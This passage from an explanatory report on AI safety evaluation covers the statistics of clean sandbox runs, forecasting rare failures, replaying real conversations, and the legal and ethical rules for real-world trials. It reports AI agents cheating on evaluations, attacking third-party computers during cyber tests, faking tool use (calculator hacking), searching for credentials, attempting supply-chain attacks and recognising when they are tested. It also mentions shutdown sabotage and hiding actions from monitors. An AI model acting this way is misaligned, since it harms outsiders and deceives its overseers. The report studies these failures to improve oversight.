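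Those incidents also show how much the configuration can matter. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main attacks, and that the filters that check for dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them. Anthropic's models in those incidents had run without such filters.

### What a clean result leaves open

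Many sandbox tests for serious misconduct find none. The rate in deployment may still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs produce no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. For the 64 cases in each condition of KnownLieBench, this approximation gives 4.7% and the exact formula gives 4.6%.

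| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

Three thousand sandbox runs without a failure are still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with as many as 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true number could be far lower, or zero. To reduce that upper limit to a single failure, testers would need three times as many clean runs as there will be uses.

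Even this bound is too low unless several assumptions hold. The runs have to be independent, and they often aren't. If the warranty company runs 100 scenarios 30 times each, and the agent's honesty depends mostly on the scenario, the test gives little more information than 100 independent runs, and the bound is nearer 3% than 0.1%. The runs also have to resemble real use, and the system must not change afterwards. The scorer has to catch every failure too, since missing half of them doubles the bound.

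A test with a single failure is still useful. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so one lie in 3,000 runs gives an upper bound of roughly 0.16% on the rate of lying. A company that discarded the run as a fluke and reported a clean test would understate the evidence and the risk.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen yet

A model's answers to the same request vary by chance, so checking only one answer misses information. A request might produce a harmless reply 99,999 times and a dangerous one once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this variation to predict failures at a much larger scale than its tests covered.

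Researchers estimated each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the request produces the harmful behaviour. For a specific harmful text, they can calculate even a tiny probability from the chances that the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for the text to appear. Most requests have a negligible elicitation probability, and the danger comes from a few with unusually high ones.

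As people send more requests, the riskiest one is likely to be worse. Jones and colleagues found that this increase roughly follows a straight line on a suitable logarithmic scale. They fitted the line to the highest values in a small sample and extended it, much as engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. In an invented example, the riskiest of 1,000 emails to the warranty agent might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a lie, while the trend predicts a 1 in 50 chance for the riskiest of a million. A plain test on the first 1,000 emails would almost certainly have produced no lies.

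The forecasts predicted when several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, would emerge at up to 1,000 times the number of requests tested. This is an advance on the 3/*n* bound, which is the same for a system that never fails and one that is about to fail. But the check used more requests of the same kind. The method accounts for the scale of deployment but not for other changes, such as new tools or longer tasks. It also assumes that the pattern continues, and a user who discovers a new trick could break that pattern.

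### Replaying real conversations

A more direct way to close the gap is to build the test from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations that people had already had with an older model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. This tests the new model on real requests, with all their variety, and a harmful reply does no damage because nobody receives it.

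The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden sexual content to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after that model's release. They then applied the same automated graders to real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results.

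Predicted and real rates generally agreed to within a factor of two to five. Across 60 comparisons, their correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because common misbehaviours are many times more frequent than rare ones, so forecasts can be several times too high or low and still rank them correctly.

The method did better at predicting the direction of change. The real rate changed by at least half for 13 kinds of forbidden content, and replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall for 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right for seven, about what guessing would achieve.

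However, a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, was about as accurate overall as replay. Replay came closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and Williams and colleagues found no support for their hypothesis that it would be the better forecast. Replay was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed substantially, but for only three of the nine whose rate hardly changed. A developer who wants early warning of a change has good reason to use replay, but doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change.

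### The largest miss and its cause

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaves as if it had searched for the answer. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. In 10 million replies, that would mean about 3,500 cases instead of the predicted 170.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations with users. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay environment. They then compared this result with GPT-5.4's behaviour on the older model's conversations, which isolated the effect of the inputs. The errors from the environment and the inputs could run in opposite directions and partly cancel, like the filter and the long week in the warranty example.

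Most of the largest errors came from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the replay software generated replies differently from the software that serves the public, and say they have fixed this. That diagnosis is encouraging because repairing software is easier than predicting what people will ask next year.

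Calculator hacking also provides evidence in favour of the method. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release. But this test was done in hindsight on one fairly common behaviour, so it is weaker evidence that the search would find something new and rare.

Replay also removes most of the clues that reveal a test. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

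### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's next action depends on files, programs and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased agent act on the live versions would risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with the company's coding agent, Codex. A second model simulated the agent's tools. It had access to the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of earlier tool replies, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model mistook the simulated work for real work in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had none of these aids, and in 49.5% when it had all of them, which is almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

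When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. This is good evidence that the simulated environment was realistic, but it doesn't yet show how well the simulation can forecast a new agent's behaviour. A new agent may take a different route through a task, which makes the original record less useful to the simulator.

### Whose conversations, and who can use them

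A forecast built from real use describes only the use in its sample. OpenAI limited the main study to users who let it use their conversations to improve its models, and says it automatically removed account details and identifying information before running the tests. The study also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through the company's business and developer services. An agent like the warranty seller would run on one of those services, so the sample would not have included its conversations.

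Outside testers face a bigger obstacle because the most informative evidence is private and so, as OpenAI acknowledges, is often available only to the companies that built the models. A government institute or a university can't repeat the study on the same data.

As a substitute for recent private data, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. For an outsider this is much better than nothing, but it would be a poor basis for approving or rejecting a release. WildChat also covers only chat, and its conversations come from one company's older models.

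The warranty company could replay customers' emails from its own archive. It would have to remove the names before sending them to the model's provider, and even then a detailed complaint about a flooded kitchen in a small village might identify its writer.

Old conversations also go out of date. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this variation, but a company still can't measure the deployment gap once and subtract it from every later test result.

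Replays will probably miss very rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately choosing riskier conversations and then correcting the estimate for that choice. To do this, testers would need a good way to predict which conversations are riskier. Separately, OpenAI found that violations of its rules for model behaviour were about twice as likely in conversations where the user's mood got worse. That helps testers find common faults, but a one-in-10-million failure that was also twice as frequent in those conversations would still occur in only one in 5 million of them.

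### The weakest-link rule

Better inputs don't make up for a missing piece of evidence elsewhere. Singh and colleagues turn this into a rule for deciding how strong a claim about deployment may be. Testers first list the kinds of evidence without which the argument for the claim would fail. They grade each one as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong, and the claim as a whole gets the lowest grade on the list:

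L(D) = min *e*(*d*), taken over every *d* in Rel(D)

Here D is the claim, Rel(D) is the list of necessary kinds of evidence, and *e*(*d*) is the grade of each. Evidence too unclear to grade counts as Absent.

One of their examples is an agent that does well on copies of ordinary websites. The logs are complete and anyone can repeat the test, so the grades for logging and repeatability are Strong. But nobody has tested whether permission checks would limit the agent's power over real accounts, so that grade is Absent, as is the grade for the claim that the agent is safe to use with real accounts. Running ten times as many website tasks would not change either Absent grade. The tests do strongly support the narrower claim that the agent completes such tasks with sandboxed tools.

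The rule doesn't produce a probability. Singh and colleagues warn that even a full set of Strong grades would not prove a claim, because the parts may interact. The result also depends heavily on the list, which testers have to derive from the possible harms. They must not drop an item because its grade is inconvenient.

The rule is a crude measure of overall evidence. It gives the same grade to a claim with one weak support and a claim with six weak ones, and it doesn't account for whether a gap in the evidence makes the system look too safe or too dangerous. It is more useful for deciding what to test next, because the grade can rise only if the weakest item improves.

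### What Zero Energy shows about a defended company

The rule helps interpret a striking sandbox result from late 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

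The arithmetic used for clean results also applies when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 independent runs, so its success on this network, under these conditions, was not luck. The 95% lower bound on its success rate is 78%, because 0.78 to the power of 12 is about 0.05.

A broader claim would be that a criminal using the public version of these models could take over a company with a competent security team. The grades below are judgements based on the published conditions.

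| Evidence the claim needs | What the test provided | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Skill against well-secured machines | Success in every completed run | Strong |
| Ability to get in from outside | A setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended | Weak |
| Resemblance to a real company's network | A small network with no cloud identity services, real users or ageing systems | Weak |
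| Success despite the models' safeguards | AISI had switched the safeguards off | Absent |
| Success against people who respond | No person or AI system was defending the network | Absent |

The broader claim therefore gets a grade of Absent, which means Zero Energy can't show whether the claim is true or false.

AISI had identified the last gap months earlier. In April it said it could not "say for sure" whether Claude Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. It planned to add automated detection and real-time response to later tests, but Zero Energy added only automated detection.

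A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that test the ability to avoid detection, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The ability to break in had apparently improved much faster than the ability to stay hidden, and a defended company relies on that difference to catch intruders.

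Other omissions may have made the models look weaker than they are. Help Net Security notes that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results. AISI therefore calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The centre also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Some of these differences raise the risk to a real company and others lower it, but nobody has measured how large they are, so their net effect is unknown.

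The evidence does support a narrower claim that is still useful to security managers. With their safeguards off, these models can take over a well-secured network of this kind from a foothold inside it if nobody intervenes. Help Net Security gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours, while The Straits Times reports just over five hours, presumably for the fastest run. If the attack set off an alarm, a security team would have had time to act if it investigated within the hour, but not if it left the alert until after the weekend.

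Mathur reports that the next version will test two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside, which should improve the second row of the table. Under the weakest-link rule, the claim about a defended company will be no better supported until AISI adds defenders and tests the models with their safeguards on.

### Why Anthropic's audits gave no warning

Zero Energy might lead people to expect too much from a model in the real world. Anthropic's pre-release audits had the opposite fault, giving no sign that its models might behave as badly as they did in the incidents of 2026.

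Anthropic's explanation is that it had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Auditors build scenarios around the misconduct they can imagine, and nobody had imagined this situation, which a misconfigured network created by accident.

Before it published its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic had already described milder forms of the underlying faults in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer for users' credentials. Anthropic regards the incidents as more severe cases of the same biased reasoning and recklessness, and says they changed its view of how serious the consequences can be. The severity of a reckless act depends largely on where it happens, since an act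 that harms nobody in a simulated vending business can harm strangers on an open network.

Anthropic had some evidence but failed to use it in time. The attacks took place during cyber tests that it routinely runs before releasing a model. These tests measure capability, so the main result is whether the agent found the hidden text. The transcript of the January incident showed an agent breaking into a third party's machine, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. It might have learned of the problem months earlier, with little extra effort, if it had checked the transcripts of capability tests for misconduct as well as success.

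Anthropic has since added tests aimed at these behaviours, including the impossible flag exercise. That exercise reproduces Mythos 5's misconduct, but its designers already knew what they were looking for, so the match is not a successful prediction. Testing whether these exercises predict behaviour in deployment will require later models. Even then, Anthropic is cautious about how far simulation results apply to the real world, and it expects that its tests still have other gaps.

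### Are sandbox results uninformative?

A sceptic could argue from these results that sandbox tests don't help predict behaviour in deployment. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every conventional test that OpenAI gave it. Prompts chosen for their difficulty predicted the direction of change no better than chance, and Anthropic's audits missed the most serious misconduct of the year. If a model recognises that it is being tested, and the test doesn't resemble real use, there seems to be little reason to trust the result.

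But in several cases misconduct in a sandbox came before related misconduct outside it. On 21 July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. One week later it discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but in both cases the agent goes beyond what its task allows to get a result. The cheating was a valid warning, but it came too late to change the test, which already had internet access.

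Cases where a sandbox result seems to have predicted a later incident are weaker evidence than they look, because people search for them after something has gone wrong. Sandboxes reveal so many faults that almost any incident will resemble some earlier result. Judging the predictions fairly would also require counting the faults that appeared in sandboxes but never caused trouble in deployment.

OpenAI's replay study avoids this problem. The researchers chose their 20 behaviours in advance and reported the results for all of them, including a forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21. The study is the best evidence against the sceptic, and shows that a well-built test can predict how often a known, fairly common fault will occur in ordinary chat. The sceptic's case is much stronger for rare and severe misconduct by agents on long tasks. The incidents of 2026 were of this kind, and the evidence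 discussed here includes no comparable study of such misconduct.

On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people install. Monitoring of real use could show whether the models rank the same way in deployment, if it counts the same acts.

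The warranty company can check its own test in the same way. Before launch, it writes down the rate of lies it expects in conversations with customers who are already covered. After launch, it has the same judge apply the same rule to real conversations. If the company expected 20 lies per 1,000 and finds 60, it can repeat the five steps in the sandbox to find out which difference it got wrong.

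## Limited trials with real people: moral conditions and legal rules

The warranty company can compare its forecast with real conversations only if it lets the agent talk to real customers. It can do this gradually, learning from each step before it puts more people at risk.

### Four steps to open release

The usual first step is shadow running, in which the agent receives copies of the day's emails and writes replies that nobody sends. Employees continue to answer the customers. The company sees how the agent handles current questions and the real records system. But customers respond only to the employees' emails, so the company doesn't find out what the agent would write to someone who hesitated after its first email.

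The agent can then send emails and charge cards with an employee's approval, so whole conversations can continue to the end. The company has to score the agent's drafts as well as the emails it sends, because a careful reviewer can make a dishonest agent look honest. The company can also check the reviewers by planting drafts with false guarantee dates and counting how many they stop. If a reviewer approves a planted draft, a second filter should catch it before it reaches a customer.

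Next, the agent acts alone for a small group of customers who have agreed to take part. Such a trial reveals practical problems but measures rare lies badly. If 500 customers join and one in 50 already has a guarantee, only about ten could fall for the lie that worries the company. If the agent lied to 2% of such customers, the trial would have about an 18% chance of catching it even once.

The company could recruit more customers who already have guarantees, but that would expose more people to being cheated. Holding each payment for two days would reduce that risk, since an employee could check the guarantee and cancel the charge.

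| Step | What it adds | Who bears the risk | When to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Current questions and real records | Customers whose emails go to the model's provider | Drafts contain more lies than the sandbox predicted, or customer data leaks |
| Acting with approval | Customers' reactions over a whole conversation | Customers, if a reviewer misses an error | Reviewers miss planted errors or can't keep up |
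| Release to a few users | Conduct without a human check | Customers in the trial and anyone else the agent contacts | A lie reaches a customer, or the agent makes a charge nobody agreed to |
| Wider release with monitoring | Rare faults and changes over time | All customers and the public | The rate of lies passes a limit set before launch, or the monitoring fails |

The company can go back a step only if it has kept the means to do so. If it dismisses its customer-service staff after a good month, nobody will be left to answer the emails when the agent has to stop. Refunds are easy to arrange, but the company can't take back a false statement that a customer has already read, so it also needs a list of everyone who received one.

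### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that releasing any technology with little operating experience behind it is a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one. He starts from David Collingridge's dilemma that a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are uncertain, but by the time they are clear, society may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually and learning from each stage, an approach that draws on Karl Popper's case for small social experiments.

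To decide when such an experiment is acceptable, he compared three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule) and adapted their requirements to technology. The table groups his conditions by moral principle, with ways the warranty company might meet each one.

| Principle | Condition | In the warranty trial |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Finish the sandbox tests and shadow running first |
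| | 2. Monitoring, with attention to privacy | Log every email and charge, and limit who can read the logs |
| | 3. Ability and willingness to change or stop the experiment | Name someone who can switch the agent off at any hour |
| | 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible | Cap each charge and delay the payment |
| | 5. Deliberate scaling up | Review the results before going from 500 customers to 5,000 |
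| | 6. Flexibility, without lock-in | Keep enough staff to take the work back |
| | 7. No undermining of resilience | Keep a phone line that works without the agent |
| Doing good | 8. A reasonable expectation of social benefit | Explain what customers gain, such as quicker and more accurate answers |
| | 9. Clear responsibilities | Put in writing who monitors, who stops the trial and who pays for harm |
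| Respecting autonomy | 10. Informed subjects | Tell customers that an AI agent is on trial and can charge their cards |
| | 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | Submit the plan to a public authority, if one will consider it |
| | 12. Subjects' influence over the experiment | Ask some customers to comment on the plan and the results |
| | 13. Freedom to withdraw | Offer a human at any point, at no cost |
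| Justice | 14. Protection for vulnerable subjects | Have a person review any conversation with a confused or distressed customer |
| | 15. A fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Recruit from every area the company serves |
| | 16. Reversal of harm or, failing that, compensation | Refund wrongful charges and pay for any losses they caused |

Van de Poel regards these conditions as obligations that hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and warns against using them as a checklist. Medical codes require a favourable balance of benefit and risk, but nobody can calculate that balance when some risks are unknown, so he asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit.

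Even so, condition 8 could rule out the warranty trial. If most customers don't need a warranty and the agent's only purpose is to sell more warranties, an entirely honest agent would still expose people to risk for little social benefit.

Other conditions make the evidence worse. Customers who know about the trial may read the agent's emails more carefully than usual, and those who volunteer may be more confident than those who don't. The agent could also learn about the trial from a notice in its inbox. The company can prevent this by informing customers in a separate message that the agent never sees.

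Excluding vulnerable customers protects them during the trial, but the company then learns nothing about how the agent treats them, and they first encounter it at full release, when fewer people are monitoring it. It is better to include them, with a human reviewer, if the company can afford to.

Employees are also part of the experiment. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to new technology at work. By the same reasoning, the reviewers in the warranty trial should know that some drafts contain planted errors and should have a say in how many drafts they check each day.

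### Outsiders who never agreed to a cyber test

The warranty company can at least ask its customers for consent. In the 2026 cyber tests, agents reached strangers who did not know a test was taking place and whom nobody could have identified beforehand.

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote the textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, proposed a form of proxy consent for such cases. Once the information that a rational person would need has been published, a group that represents people facing similar risks can be asked to consent on their behalf. For example, an association of software maintainers might agree to tests with internet access on behalf of maintainers. Van de Poel doubts that this works. If the group has to be unanimous, one member can block an experiment that would benefit everyone else, and if a majority is enough, the outvoted members haven't consented. The necessary information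 may also not exist, because the risks of a new technology are partly unknown.

His alternative is collective approval combined with protections for each individual. As a government body, AISI has a better claim to democratic legitimacy than a private company. But a general mandate to test models does not in itself give permission to expose particular people to them, and collective approval alone would leave those people without the protections in conditions 12 to 16.

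The 2026 incidents put strangers at risk for knowledge that testers could largely have obtained in other ways, which fails condition 1. A defender of open-internet testing could build on Irregular's point that real attackers use the internet, and argue that a test that endangers a few strangers might protect millions. This argument has some force, but only for facts that testers can't learn in a sealed copy of the network. When testers need a live target, they can attack an organisation that has given written permission, as security firms normally do.

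If a test reaches an outsider, the testers' first duty after stopping it is to tell that person. People who don't know what happened cannot withdraw from the experiment, repair their computers or claim compensation. None of the organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusions, so they probably could not have done any of these things if Anthropic had kept quiet.

### Regulatory sandboxes under Article 57

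In a European Union regulatory sandbox, a public authority oversees the development and testing of an AI system for a limited time before the system reaches the market. The EU AI Act's chapter *Measures in Support of Innovation* requires the developer and the authority to agree on a plan that sets out the aims, methods and timetable. The plan may include trials with real people. If the authority finds a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce, it can suspend or end the testing.

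Each EU member state originally had until 2 August 2026 to open at least one sandbox. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox when negotiators agreed on the delay in May.

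The amendment also allows the European Commission's AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox, mainly for systems whose developer also made the underlying model and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The warranty company bought its model from another firm, so it would have to apply to a national sandbox.

### Real-world testing and consent under Articles 60 and 61

Article 60 covers trials outside a regulatory sandbox, but only for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in education, employment and critical infrastructure. The law firm WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) lists the conditions, including these:

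- The developer submits a testing plan, and the national authority approves it. Unless national law provides otherwise, 30 days of silence can count as approval.
- The trial lasts no longer than it needs to and at most six months, with one possible extension of another six.
- Qualified people oversee the trial, and participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability get appropriate protection.
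- People can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- The developer reports any serious incident and fixes the problem at once, or else suspends or ends the trial.

The 2026 amendment kept these conditions and extended Article 60 to AI in many products that have their own EU safety laws. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar trials for a further group of products, such as vehicles. The main obligations for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products, according to the law firm VdA.

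Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires participants' freely given, informed consent before they take part. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, the developer must explain the trial's purpose, its expected length and any inconvenience it may cause. It must also tell participants how to have the system's decisions reversed, and that they can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. A recital, which explains the Act's rules, makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test.

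Suppose an employer tests a system that ranks job applicants. An applicant may agree to take part only because she fears that refusing would count against her, even if the consent form says it won't. If the system wrongly ranks her last and the employer corrects the ranking six months later, somebody else will already have the job. The trial would meet the reversibility condition only if a person could overrule the ranking before the employer acted on it.

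Trials of agents are even harder to reverse, because agents act as well as recommend. Although a company can cancel a warranty, it has no way to recall a stranger's personal details once an agent has emailed them to someone.

Selling appliance warranties is not among the high-risk uses that WilmerHale lists, so the warranty company could probably run its trial without approval under Article 60 or consent under Article 61. Consumer and data protection law would still apply. Van de Poel's conditions are therefore stricter for this company than the AI Act's rules.

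These consent rules give little protection to people outside the test. The EU AI Act defines the subject of a real-world test as a person who participates in it, which would not normally include a stranger whom an AI agent contacts uninvited. The stranger's main protection is the developer's liability for any damage the test causes.

### What a regulatory sandbox protects a developer from

Suppose the warranty agent enters a national sandbox and sells 30 customers cover they don't need. The company has followed the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

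| Possible consequence | The company's position |
|---|---|
| A fine under the AI Act | Protected |
| A fine under consumer law | Protected only if the consumer authority helped to supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance |
| Claims from the customers | Fully liable |
| An order to stop the trial | The authority can still issue one |
| Approval to sell the system | None, though a report on the trial may speed up later checks |

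The report in the last row, called an exit report, describes what the developer did in the sandbox and the results. The authorities and certifying bodies that later assess the system must take it "positively into account". But it gives no presumption of conformity, so the developer must still show that the system complies with the law. The legal scholar Deirdre Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, expects this to deter some developers, since they could spend the same effort on the ordinary route to market.

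Other researchers want the law to grant that presumption so that developers don't have to prove the same things twice. But Ahern raises the concern of "risk-washing", in which taking part gives the public a false impression of safety. This concern is reasonable because an authority can supervise a trial well and still see only a few hundred conversations.

The best-known evidence for regulatory sandboxes comes from finance. According to a major study cited in The Regulatory Review, firms that joined the UK's financial technology sandbox raised significantly more capital afterwards than comparable firms that didn't. This shows that investors valued participation, but not that the firms' products harmed fewer people.

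National differences could make an exit report harder to interpret. Ahern warns that authorities may read the same law differently and that developers may then choose the most convenient sandbox. A report from a strict authority would be better evidence than one from a lenient authority, but a customer could not easily tell which kind of authority had issued it.

### Who should pay for harm during a trial

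Jon Truby of Qatar University and several co-authors would protect developers further. According to The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI*, they were responding to proposals for strict liability, which would make developers pay for any harm their systems cause, even if they took every reasonable care. They argue that this would amount to a ban on developing systems that are very hard to test in advance. In their version of a sandbox, developers would test under a regulator's supervision and could face liability only after successful testing.

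Their proposal would give developers less reason to hide early faults from the regulator, and might lead them to attempt riskier systems with larger benefits. Truby and his co-authors concede that their main examples come from financial technology and that the approach may need more research before regulators apply it to AI generally.

The AI Act keeps developers liable. The Regulatory Review reports criticism that this may deter them from joining a sandbox, which supports Truby's concern. It also points out that in fields such as healthcare and employment, individuals bear the consequences of a failed test. Removing the developer's liability would leave the injured person with the loss unless somebody else pays.

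Liability also gives developers a reason to be careful. Suppose a trial has a 1% chance of causing €500,000 of harm, and a €3,000 precaution would prevent it. The precaution prevents €5,000 of harm on average, so a liable developer has a financial reason to pay for it. Without liability, the developer would have no financial reason to do so unless the authority ordered the precaution, and the authority may not know that it exists. Ahern expects many national authorities to struggle to find enough skilled staff, so relying on them to identify every useful precaution would be risky.

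Compulsory insurance could partly address both concerns, since it would limit the developer's losses and still compensate the victim. Insurers could charge careful developers less. However, they might refuse to cover a system whose risks nobody can estimate, and a public fund would then have to pay. Whatever the arrangement, the case for lifting liability is weakest when the people harmed are outsiders, who get neither the information nor the choice that participants have.

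### The AI Kill Switch Act and harm during tests

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in the US Congress. Lieu's office says the bill is meant to ensure that developers of the most powerful systems can slow, suspend or shut them down (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert lists it as under deliberation (*AI Kill Switch Act including performance monitoring requirement*, 2026).

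The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a response, up to a shutdown, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. Covered incidents include sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include "loss of control", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

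But an event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions. It doesn't define "other structured testing".

In the case of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a structured test throughout, so the attack was exempt. The department could reply that Hugging Face was not part of the test, so the attack on it happened outside the testing. The wording allows either reading. Its drafters may not have considered the problem, because the text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure.

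Some exemption is sensible. Testers deliberately tempt models to resist shutdown or hide their actions. If every such result triggered a federal report and a possible shutdown order, companies would have a reason to test less. Congress could avoid discouraging tests by exempting only events whose effects stay inside the test environment. The department would update the definitions of covered companies and technologies each year, but the bill gives it no power to update the definition of a covered incident.

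The bill also applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to others, so it would not cover AISI and probably would not cover smaller testing firms.

The EU rules leave a similar gap. Article 60 requires incident reports from developers who run a real-world trial, and Article 57 covers trials inside a regulatory sandbox. Neither specifically covers a sealed test that accidentally reaches the public. It is therefore unclear whether the Kill Switch bill or these articles would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, although ordinary laws on computer intrusion and damages might still apply.

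### Could a test wrong the system itself?

Many propensity tests deceive the model, and some put it in situations that would distress a person, such as being threatened with replacement. Van de Poel defines harm as an adverse effect on somebody's interests, so by this definition a test can harm a model only if the model has interests.

One position is that only beings that can feel have interests, and that there is no good evidence that current models feel anything. A model that writes about its distress may be reproducing the way people write. On this view, lying to a model is no worse than lying to a character in a video game.

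Some people accept the same standard but are more cautious, because nobody has a reliable test for feeling in a machine. They argue that if there is a realistic chance that models can suffer, testers should take easy precautions, such as avoiding needlessly cruel scenarios and stopping a run once they have the answer they need. Even a small chance of suffering matters more when testers repeat a scenario a million times.

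Others think that an entity with goals or preferences could have interests even if it feels nothing. If so, a test that frustrates a model's goals might wrong it, though it is unclear whether a model has stable goals of its own or only those in its instructions.

Psychologists sometimes deceive human volunteers, usually with an ethics committee's approval and an explanation afterwards. Explaining afterwards makes less sense for a model that keeps no memory of the test. Testers can more easily let the model stop, as Anthropic did when it allowed its research model to end a broken task. That would spare the model some harm if it has interests.
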